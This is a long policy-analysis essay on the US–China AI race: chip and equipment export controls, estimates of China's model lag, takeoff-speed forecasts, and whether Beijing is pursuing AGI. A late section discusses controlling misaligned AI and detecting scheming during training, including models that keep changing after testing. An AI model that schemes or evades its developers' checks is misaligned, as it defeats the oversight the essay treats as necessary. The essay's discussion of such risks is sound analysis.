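But "not imminent" covers two different situations. AI might stall, which would make a lead worth little, or it might improve steadily for 15 years, which would make a lead matter well before AGI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The *Foreign Affairs* question largely leaves out steady improvement, which is what most forecasts of a 2030s AGI describe.

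#### What do the controls cost American companies?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that new licensing requirements on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. The requirements also cut the company's expected sales in one quarter by $8 billion, according to a footnote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank that has long opposed broad controls, argues that lower revenue would mean less research and eventually worse American chips.

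This could take years to show, so it deserves more weight if AGI is late. The evidence for it so far is weak. SemiAnalysis, quoted by ICLE, found that the first two years of controls were among the best ever for American makers of chipmaking equipment, because other customers replaced the lost sales within a few quarters. A CSIS study cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. Western AI companies have also been buying nearly everything Nvidia can produce, so Nvidia can usually sell a chip elsewhere if it can't sell it in China. That would change if demand weakened or production caught up with it, which is much more likely over ten years than over two.

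China can also retaliate. In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Triolo points to China's restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which give Beijing leverage. The longer export controls last, the more time both governments have to use such measures and to find other suppliers.

#### Does it matter who has the chips?

David Manheim makes a more basic objection in his post on chip production. He argues that if AGI comes before 2028, new chip factories will open too late to matter. If AI instead adds a few percentage points to growth each year, the countries that use it most will gain the most, wherever the chips are. Chips will move to where they earn the most, and a ban works like a large tax that smugglers and middlemen find ways around. A Chinese factory could benefit from an American model, and OpenAI could rent a datacentre in a country with cheap power.

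He adds that chips a quarter as efficient are still worth running wherever electricity costs less than a quarter as much. He is right about the power bill, but the chips must also have a low price per unit of computing, and export controls raise that price for Chinese firms.

A reader who works on chip export policy replied that a leaky ban can still be worth having. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions, but at $15–20 a barrel below the world price. The reader added that with ten times as many chips, America could run ten times as many AI agents as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good. On this view, controls matter a great deal if AGI comes between 2025 and 2035, but China could catch up in chipmaking after that.

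Manheim partly conceded in an addendum to his post, writing that production policy still seems unimportant to him but that export controls probably do matter. He maintained that Chinese investment will "swamp" Western production after 2035. Another commenter doubted this, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. China would have to nearly double its spending to overtake them, even if theirs stayed flat. That is possible in ten years, but more money would not by itself give China EUV machines.

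### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

China was paying for its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its national chip fund and the *Made in China 2025* plan both started years earlier. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry estimate that the state will have put well over $150 billion into chips between 2014 and 2030, or at least $9 billion a year on average. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier.

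This history shows that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, but not what China would have done without any controls, because earlier restrictions were already in force. By 2022 China had gone three years without EUV machines, and Huawei had replaced Google's Android after losing full access to it in 2019.

The effort grew after 2022. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose 53% in early 2025, while overall chip investment fell slightly, according to The Cipher Brief. Some of that spending may have been stockpiling. Gregory Allen of CSIS said in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* that the delay before the December 2024 rules mattered because China was stockpiling. Announcing controls slowly, one product at a time, gives a rival a reason to replace foreign machines and time to import them before the controls take effect.

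The clearest evidence for faster substitution is that SMIC is now willing to help Chinese lithography firms. But this is an effect of equipment controls, which Thompson wants to tighten. Those controls have given China more reason to build its own machines and have also limited how many chips SMIC can make in the meantime. Allen, quoted by ICLE, says SMIC had planned to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month and managed only the low tens of thousands.

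There is less evidence that selling finished chips would slow substitution. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to controlled American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, and who dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. An executive who wants to buy the chips has a reason to say so, but the Chinese government's conditions on imports support the same claim. If Beijing guarantees Huawei a market whatever Washington does, American sales mostly add to China's total chip supply.

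Chinese developers have also adapted their software. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each of its Nvidia H800 chips to communication with other chips, to make up for the slower connections that the export rules required. Jin and colleagues measured how often programmers copied open language-model projects on GitHub to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

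These are correlations over a period when Chinese open models were improving quickly for other reasons. Washington still would not be able to reverse any gains in efficiency by changing its rules. But American companies can also use published methods, and they have more chips to use them on. ICLE adds that engineers who spend time saving computing power have less time to improve the models in other ways.

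Ansari reports a model by Yoon and colleagues (2026) that supports part of Thompson's case. In the model, overly strict controls can speed up innovation in the target country, while lax ones let it get around them, so the best policy would lie somewhere in between. The model gives little indication of whether US controls are too strict or too lax, but they have been leaky enough that circumvention looks like the larger problem so far. The timing of the innovation also matters. If strict controls lead China to develop EUV in 2037 instead of 2039, that won't affect a race that ends in 2033.

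### How long could strict controls preserve a lead?

In its reply to critics of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project compared sloppy and strict enforcement of export controls. With sloppy enforcement, the United States has a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030. With strict enforcement, it has a strong lead in 2027 and keeps it past 2035. On these figures, enforcement matters more if AGI arrives in the early 2030s than if it arrives in 2027, when the United States is ahead in both cases.

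The project presents this as a judgement rather than a model result. In its lax case, China also has to get chips from somewhere. Huawei made only about 3% of the world's new AI computing power in early 2026, so Chinese factories are very unlikely to bring China level with the US by 2030. If the US lead does disappear that soon, it will probably be because Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented American chips. Chip controls therefore matter most until 2030. Equipment controls matter more after that, because strict ones could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips by several years.

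Better enforcement would be cheap compared with what companies spend on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, had a budget of about $200 million. The AI Futures Project cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for another $57 million, including $12 million for a register of AI chips and random checks on where they are. The political difficulty is harder to estimate. To last until 2035, strict controls would have to survive at least two more presidential elections and keep Dutch and Japanese support.

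Controls could also gain force with time. If a single training run comes to need millions of chips, as CSIS expects, China will no longer be able to rely on pooling the chips it has. Delay therefore strengthens the controls as long as training requirements grow faster than China's own chip production. The paper also warns that China has strong reason to look for alternatives, such as algorithms that need far fewer chips, just as it became a leader in electric cars without mastering the petrol engine.

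#### Anthropic's case for acting now

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that the chance to lock in a 12–24 month lead may not last long. It wants the government to close gaps in the controls, including smuggling, foreign datacentres and equipment. It also wants measures to stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and more exports of American AI to other countries. The paper cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

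Anthropic's argument for urgency is that an early advantage grows. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms, which make every chip more useful. Its models then take over part of the research. A country that gets ahead early in this process could stay ahead after the chip gap starts to close.

An early advantage in chips would last into the 2030s only if American companies kept most of what they learned with it secret. But the AI Futures Project describes research ideas leaking constantly, and *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) points out that chip controls can't take back a model's weights once a lab has published them.

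The 2026 deadline also depends on Anthropic's expectation that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. If AGI arrives in 2035, Washington could tighten chip controls in 2030 and still affect the outcome. It would have less time to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, because every advanced machine that China imports before then adds to its chip output for years, and Chinese engineers can take it apart to learn how it works.

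### The rules and their enforcement in late 2026

The Trump administration has loosened the controls on finished chips. In December 2025 it announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is much weaker than the company's newest chips. A final rule in January 2026 put this into effect. The government used to refuse licences for chips of this class by default. It now reviews each application for an eligible buyer in China or Macau on its merits, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay*. The change did not apply to more powerful chips.

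Under the terms Brookings describes, sales to China may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, sellers must check who their buyers are to prevent military use, and the US government takes 25% of the price. Some lawyers and commentators consider that payment illegal because it resembles a fee for an export licence. At the end of February 2026, no H200s had reached China under the new policy because American security reviews were still under way and Beijing had not finished its import rules.

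If companies used the whole quota, China would receive one chip for every two that American customers bought, a much larger share than its own factories can supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended chip sales in a 2026 interview by arguing that China already has enough computing power. Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* called this argument incoherent. Chinese companies' complaints about shortages also count against it.

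The administration still officially aims to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the controls to cover more machines and be better enforced. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that gaps remained, particularly in controls on DUV machines and their maintenance. Washington has therefore not completed the half of Thompson's proposal meant to hold China back in the long run, though it has adopted the half that helps China in the short run.

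The US government has also begun to control the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration repealed it that May, but kept the legal powers behind it. In 2026 the government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could receive its Mythos and Fable models. International access to the more widely used of the two resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

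The US still enforces its chip rules unevenly. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. According to US officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

Chinese companies can also use controlled chips without importing them. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian datacentres that use these chips. The current controls allow this because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, but by mid-May the Senate had not passed the bill.

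## What is a lead worth if AI progress speeds up slowly?

The US uses export controls to extend its lead over China, and Chinese spies try to shorten it. How much a few months' lead matters depends on how fast research is moving. If AI makes research run 25 times faster, a four-month lead is worth 100 months of ordinary progress, or more than eight years. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the same lead is worth eight months.

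A late start does not make a takeoff slow. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median dates for the automated coder and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. Both forecasts have long tails of late dates, which can make the gap between the medians much longer than the median gap. His median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

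Each combination of date and speed already has a published story.

| | Takeoff lasts about a year | Takeoff lasts several years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts before 2030 | *AI 2027*: the American lead in chips is large, and a few months can decide the outcome | *A History of the Future*: both countries have time to build their own chip industries, and neither wins |
| Starts in the 2030s | Dean's fast branch: one American company finishes before anyone else can react | Dean's slow branch: China builds more than the United States and wins |

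A slower takeoff lets either country build more before it is over, whereas a later one changes how many chips each country has at the start.

### How far behind is China in late 2026?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, similarly put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April (CAISI, 2026). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this June model roughly matched GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it matched an American model from February.

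In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which for a few weeks seemed to have closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best of them at front-end coding. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, put the remaining gap at weeks. But a joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in cybersecurity. TheZvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months behind overall, and at least four. By September, new American releases had pushed it from third to ninth in one ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

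More recent estimates are a little longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the gap could grow to nine. Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips in Asian datacentres to Chinese companies, and American companies have made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between released models at the end of 2026.

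It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index that shows it roughly unchanged.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports LiveBench scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic model. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. Scores bunch together when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of publicly available maths problems from school competitions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

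Even a gap measured in months depends on the method. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, have been on average four months, or eight points on its index, behind closed ones. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is nearly seven months of average progress. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* attributes such differences partly to irregular model releases. A Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal, so comparing it with the next model up or down gives a lag that is too short or too long.

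All these measures leave out unreleased models and how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run. They also show how long ago American companies reached a given level, which differs from how long China would need to reach it alone. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale. If so, part of China's speed depends on having American models to copy, and the lag would probably grow if American companies stopped releasing their best models.

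### What does a four-month lead buy?

The figure of 25 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the research papers behind *AI 2027*. It is their estimate for AI researchers as good as the best human, each 30 times as fast, with 30 of them for every researcher the company employs. In their main calculation:

1. Every researcher works 30 times faster, but the chips do not. Each therefore has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking, which cuts progress per hour to about 22% of normal. The result is 30 × 0.22, or about 7.
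2. Having 30 times as many researchers triples the speed. They can plan experiments better and stop bad ones early, but they can't run 30 times as many.
3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies the speed by 2.5.
4. Copies of one AI share its blind spots, which roughly halves the speed.

Multiplying these gives 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, or about 26. Another method started from a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies and gave 24. A third gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high.

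The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much a company of top researchers would achieve. The 22% comes from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted by judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% ranges are 8 to 139 for one method and 5 to 112 for the other. If the true figure is 5, a four-month lead is worth 20 months.

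The multiplier also covers only software, meaning better algorithms and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to more compute, which automated AI researchers don't immediately speed up. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a software multiplier of m speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (1 + m)/2.

| Software multiplier | Four-month lead, software only | Four-month lead, overall |
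|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 25 | 100 months | 52 months |
| 250 | 1,000 months | about 500 months |

AI development at Anthropic is still close to the first row of the table. Forecasters estimated a 1.7x speed-up in November, which would make a four-month lead worth about seven months of progress without the speed-up.

"Ordinary progress" also gets harder over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. A hundred months of human research starting from a very advanced system would therefore achieve less than the previous hundred months did. Lifland told AXRP that his team had wrongly assumed in its original timelines model that doubling the speed of research always doubles the speed of progress.

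#### Why does compute set a limit?

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose coding takes 80% of the time in AI research and becomes 100 times faster. Research as a whole then becomes only 4.8 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at almost the same figure, 5, for an AI that automates coding. For research to become 25 times faster, the parts that don't speed up can make up no more than 4% of the original time, and waiting for experiments to finish could easily take more than that.

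The best reply is that AI might need fewer experiments. In the model Lifland described on the AXRP podcast, a researcher with five times better judgement gets five times as much out of the same compute. If AI becomes much better than people at choosing experiments, the 4% limit no longer applies. But the largest multipliers depend on this skill, and Lifland also said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how fast AI improves at it.

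*Takeoff Forecast* also estimates how long humans would take to reach each AI milestone without AI help or more compute. The medians are four years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, 19 more to a researcher vastly better than any human, and 95 more to superintelligence. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* notes that the total is well over a century. If AI only doubled the speed of research, these steps would still take about 59 years without more compute. A slow takeoff that ends within a decade must therefore get much of its progress from more compute or from AI speedups that grow later.

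That second possibility keeps short leads important even when the takeoff starts slowly. In the slow branch of Dean's story, the United States ends up four months behind, which he calls a huge gap in capability. Research is moving very fast by then, although it took two years to reach that speed. A slow start gives the trailing country time to overtake before progress becomes fast, but it doesn't make being behind at the end any safer.

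### Why would a slow takeoff help China?

Dean expects a fast takeoff to favour the United States because it starts with more compute. A slow one gives China time to catch up in chips and expand its industry. He also expects AI in a slow takeoff to learn mainly from use in the real world, where China's larger numbers of robots and people could provide more experience.

Suppose the United States starts with five times as much compute as China, and China's compute grows 30% a year relative to America's. The American advantage is still 4.1 to one after a nine-month takeoff. It falls to 2.7 to one after the 29 months of Dean's slow branch, and disappears after about six years. If the relative growth is 9% a year, which better matches recent growth in Chinese chipmaking, the advantage is still 4.1 to one after 29 months. To catch up, China therefore needs a takeoff that lasts a long time or starts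 late, or much faster growth than it has now.

Whether AI can take off quickly on existing chips depends on two numbers, m and β, in the model that Lifland described on AXRP. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI better at choosing experiments, which multiplies research effort by 10^m, but the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Accumulated research, R, therefore grows at a rate proportional to R^(m/β). If m is larger than β, each gain comes sooner than the last and progress takes off, whereas a smaller m means the gains come further and further apart unless someone adds more chips.

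*My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how a takeoff could stretch over decades. AI gets a little smarter and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra output makes AI smarter again. The number and quality of a country's factories would then matter about as much as its best research lab.

### How do the two countries compare?

Dean puts China five times ahead in energy, talent and robots by 2028–30, and five times behind in capital and compute. Current figures support the direction of most of these guesses, but some of today's gaps are smaller.

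#### Electricity

In 2024 China generated about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States, roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours to 4,400. This gap hardly matters in an early takeoff. The leading company in *AI 2027* has the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would use about 3% of American electricity at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

The leading company in Dean's story has 400 million in 2033. With today's chips, that would take about 560 gigawatts, more than all American power stations produce on average. If better chips did the same work with a quarter of the power, the company would still need over a quarter of America's 2024 electricity output, or about 12% of China's. American companies can build datacentres abroad, as they do in Dean's story, but that makes them easier to spy on.

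#### Robots

China had over two million industrial robots in 2024 and was installing about 300,000 a year. The United States had roughly 400,000, about a fifth as many, rather than the tenth that Dean gives. The gap in new installations was wider, at about nine to one.

Most of these machines repeat fixed movements in factories. They can't do the varied work that Dean expects from robots in the 2030s. Robots still succeed at only about 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's digest of the AI Index. China's advantage is that its factories already make motors, batteries and other parts cheaply and in large numbers. Even if American companies solve the software first, they could lose to Chinese companies that copy it and build the robots at lower cost.

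#### Researchers

In Dean's slow branch, China has five times as many AI researchers as the US, or twice as many after adjusting for quality. The AI Index figures reported by Caixin Global are consistent with a smaller gap. In those figures, China accounts for 41% of top papers, but American organisations produced 50 notable models and Chinese organisations produced 30.

The United States also recruits AI researchers from around the world. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who was born in Russia and studied in Canada. This advantage depends on immigration policy and could disappear faster than China could train replacements for the researchers it loses. Human researchers will matter longest in a slow takeoff where AI remains poor at choosing experiments.

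#### Money and customers

America's clearest advantage apart from chips is money. Caixin Global reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. Comparing only private investment leaves out Chinese state funding, but in 2025 Chinese companies were also spending only about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips.

Revenue could widen this gap, since companies with more customers can buy more chips. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models in China and expects a price war to keep the industry unprofitable until perhaps 2030, Mint reports. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but at that rate it would reach only about $3.4 billion in 2030. Investors are more hopeful, and Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in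 July.

Low prices help Chinese models spread. Kimi K3 costs an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Flanders-China. But when a foreign company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the Chinese developer usually gets neither payment nor data about how people use it. If AI in the 2030s learns mainly from use, as in Dean's slow branch, China may have to stop giving its best models away.

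#### China's other constraints

China also has economic problems that the takeoff stories mostly leave out. A long property slump has weakened household spending and left many local governments short of money. The population has been falling since 2022, and more than a fifth of people are over 60, so pensions and healthcare will compete with AI for public money throughout the 2030s.

China's shrinking population will affect its research later than its budget. A 28-year-old researcher in 2035 was born in 2007, when China still had about 16 million births a year. Births began to fall steeply after 2017, and children born since then will not turn 28 until the mid-2040s. Ageing also gives China a stronger reason to build robots, which could partly replace the missing workers.

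A slow takeoff could put American AI funding at risk. Private investors can pull out if profits disappoint for several years, while the Chinese government can keep funding chips and robots that lose money. Investors may never pull out, though, if AI keeps earning enough to pay for the next generation of chips.

### Could a late takeoff still be fast?

If AGI arrives later, there will probably be many more chips to run it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, 5% of the leading company's compute in 2027 can run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher. With 40 times as many chips, as in Dean's story, the same share could run eight million copies of a model that size.

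The effect on speed is smaller than those numbers suggest. In an informal poll cited by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2, towards the upper end. Extrapolating that range to 40 times as much compute gives a factor of about 1.3 to 3, which could shorten a two-year takeoff to between eight and 18 months if nothing else changed.

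The speed of takeoff also depends on why AGI is late. If nobody has found a crucial idea, the chips needed to use it will already exist when someone does, and takeoff could be very fast, as in Dean's fast branch. But if the delay is because AGI needs enormous models or slow real-world training, the larger stock of chips may be only just enough to run it. Lifland also told AXRP that he expects growth in computing power to slow a lot in the 2030s, which would leave a large stock of chips but fewer additions each year.

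Automated chip design and production could also speed up a takeoff that starts slowly. The AI Futures Model ignores both, so Lifland shortens its predictions to allow for them and for automation across the economy. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks that counting automated chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. If they are right, China has less time to catch up. But the extra speed would come from fabs, machine tools and robots, so it could help China more than the United States if takeoff starts late. An early takeoff would instead help whoever controls the advanced fabs in Taiwan and ASML's machines.

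In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their model in the other direction. In the old version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. The new version simulates the training of a new AI model, which is usually needed before the algorithm can speed up further research. This makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead made a similar adjustment by hand, setting a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AGI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

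### Does a slower takeoff make AI easier to control?

More time would help most with checking whether solutions work. The company in *AI 2027* has a few months to deal with its misaligned AI, and the one in Dean's fast branch takes only two months to prepare for its next model. Neither company has enough time to test a solution, see it fail and try another.

Suppose a company uses its whole four-month lead for alignment work. At a multiplier of 25, its AIs could in principle do 100 months' worth of research in that time, but its human staff would still have only four months to find out whether they can trust the results. At a multiplier of 2, the AIs would do only eight months' worth, and people could check a much larger share of it. A three-month pause would also give up only six months of ordinary software progress instead of 75.

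But a slow takeoff creates other risks. More companies and countries are likely to reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, and each has to keep its AI under control. Businesses and armies will also have had years to become dependent on AI, so it will be harder to switch off if researchers discover a problem.

The safe outcome in Dean's slow branch also requires old safety methods to keep working, including ways to detect scheming during training and steer a model away from it. But the AIs in that branch learn continuously from their work, so they keep changing after their developers test them. Dean assumes the old methods can still work despite those changes. If they can't, the extra years of alignment research would help much less.

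## Is China running the same race?

As of late 2026, no public evidence shows that the Chinese government is trying to beat the United States to AGI. Several Chinese companies say they want to build it, and they are only six to nine months behind, but Beijing's published plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. That strategy suits a country that expects AGI to take a long time. If AGI doesn't arrive until the 2030s, Beijing will have years to benefit from the strategy and time to change it.

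### Did Beijing commit in 2026?

In *AI 2027*, Beijing merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in August 2026 and concluded that this had apparently not happened. Its forecasters say they aren't China experts, but think they would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the projects and made computing power a top priority.

Their prediction about the gap was more accurate. The scenario puts the best Chinese model about six months behind at this point, which they judged basically right. Epoch AI's index put the gap at about four months, but they suspected it was larger, because a four-month gap would mean China already had a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it didn't seem to. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, though they weren't confident.

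China therefore reached the predicted lag without pooling its chips, and it can still pool them later. The project earlier estimated that pooling could give one Chinese team about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek had, without any new factories. If AGI is a decade away, Beijing can wait years before deciding whether to pool them.

A secret merger is possible but would be hard to hide. It would take chips away from companies that are fighting a price war and releasing new models every few months, and their customers would notice. Chinese companies also still publish the weights of many of their best models, which a government running a secret national project would probably stop.

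### The "fast follow" strategy

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, describes a different Chinese strategy in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Some observers call it "fast follow", and it has three parts:

- China works to catch up in chipmaking, which it expects to take ten years.
- In the meantime it accepts somewhat weaker models. Smuggled chips and stolen research keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.
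- It puts AI into robots, drones, factories and weapons faster than the United States does. A weaker AI in wide use could then be worth more than a better one that mostly answers questions in a datacentre.

Alexander says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is an outsider's reading of Chinese strategy. He infers that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence, because otherwise a lag of one or two years would alarm them. He names Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as a notable exception.

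The danger of such a lag depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose China is 18 months behind. In the nine-month takeoff of *AI 2027*, the United States would reach superintelligence nine months before China automated its coding. In the 29-month takeoff of Dean's slow branch, China would automate its coding 11 months before the United States reached superintelligence.

The ten-year estimate for chips looks optimistic, since most forecasts put Chinese EUV machines and parity in chip output after 2035. A fast follower would do best if AGI came around 2040 and worst if it came in 2028.

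#### Do Chinese policy documents support this reading?

The main document is the "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in August. It covers the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the plan's targets are for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan also aims for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

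These targets measure adoption, and China could meet them with models well behind the frontier. A related manufacturing plan, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

China's AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to exploring ways to develop it. Even that line is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and implies something useful in many industries.

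The documents fit the third part of the fast-follow reading well, and China's years of spending on chips fit the first. The second part, accepting a lag, is an inference, since a government is unlikely to announce that it is content to come second. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country a world leader by 2030. AI Plus also calls for more computing power, data and talent, and for research into several approaches to AI, so it leaves room for a bigger effort at the frontier.

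Beijing's behaviour is better evidence than its plans. A government that expected AGI in 2028 would presumably take every good chip it could get. Beijing instead put conditions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chip industry. That gives up computing power now for independence in the 2030s, which makes much more sense if the contest will last that long. (Beijing may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again.)

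### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, writes in a book chapter that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

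In the 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think today's methods probably can't reach it. They add that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and that nothing suggests a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies are racing each other to AGI.

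Transformer describes how those companies have used the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

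All this shows that American companies benefit from the story, but they could benefit from it even if it were true. The sources also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Transformer's article is largely based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite that same paper.

#### What Chinese companies want

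The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Transformer argues that their companies invest a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

But a small budget doesn't show a lack of ambition, especially when export controls limit what the money can buy. Chinese companies would hardly have stayed only months behind American ones if they only wanted to build cheap applications, even allowing for how much they have copied from American models.

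#### What the Chinese state pays for

State spending is harder to interpret. An AGI race requires chips, but so do cars, phones and missiles, and China's heavy spending on chips began eight years before ChatGPT. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but he was arguing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and his company was selling AI to the Pentagon.

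A state-run laboratory with a large share of China's best chips would be better evidence of a race. Transformer finds no concerted move toward such a laboratory.

By that standard, the US government isn't racing either. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but competing companies still control American AI. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win would not do.

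The two countries are therefore more alike than either side of the debate suggests. In both, companies are trying to build AGI while the government mostly wants economic growth, military uses and independence from the other country. The main difference is that the American companies have far more money and chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about Beijing's priorities so far, but some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI even so.

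#### A different route to AGI

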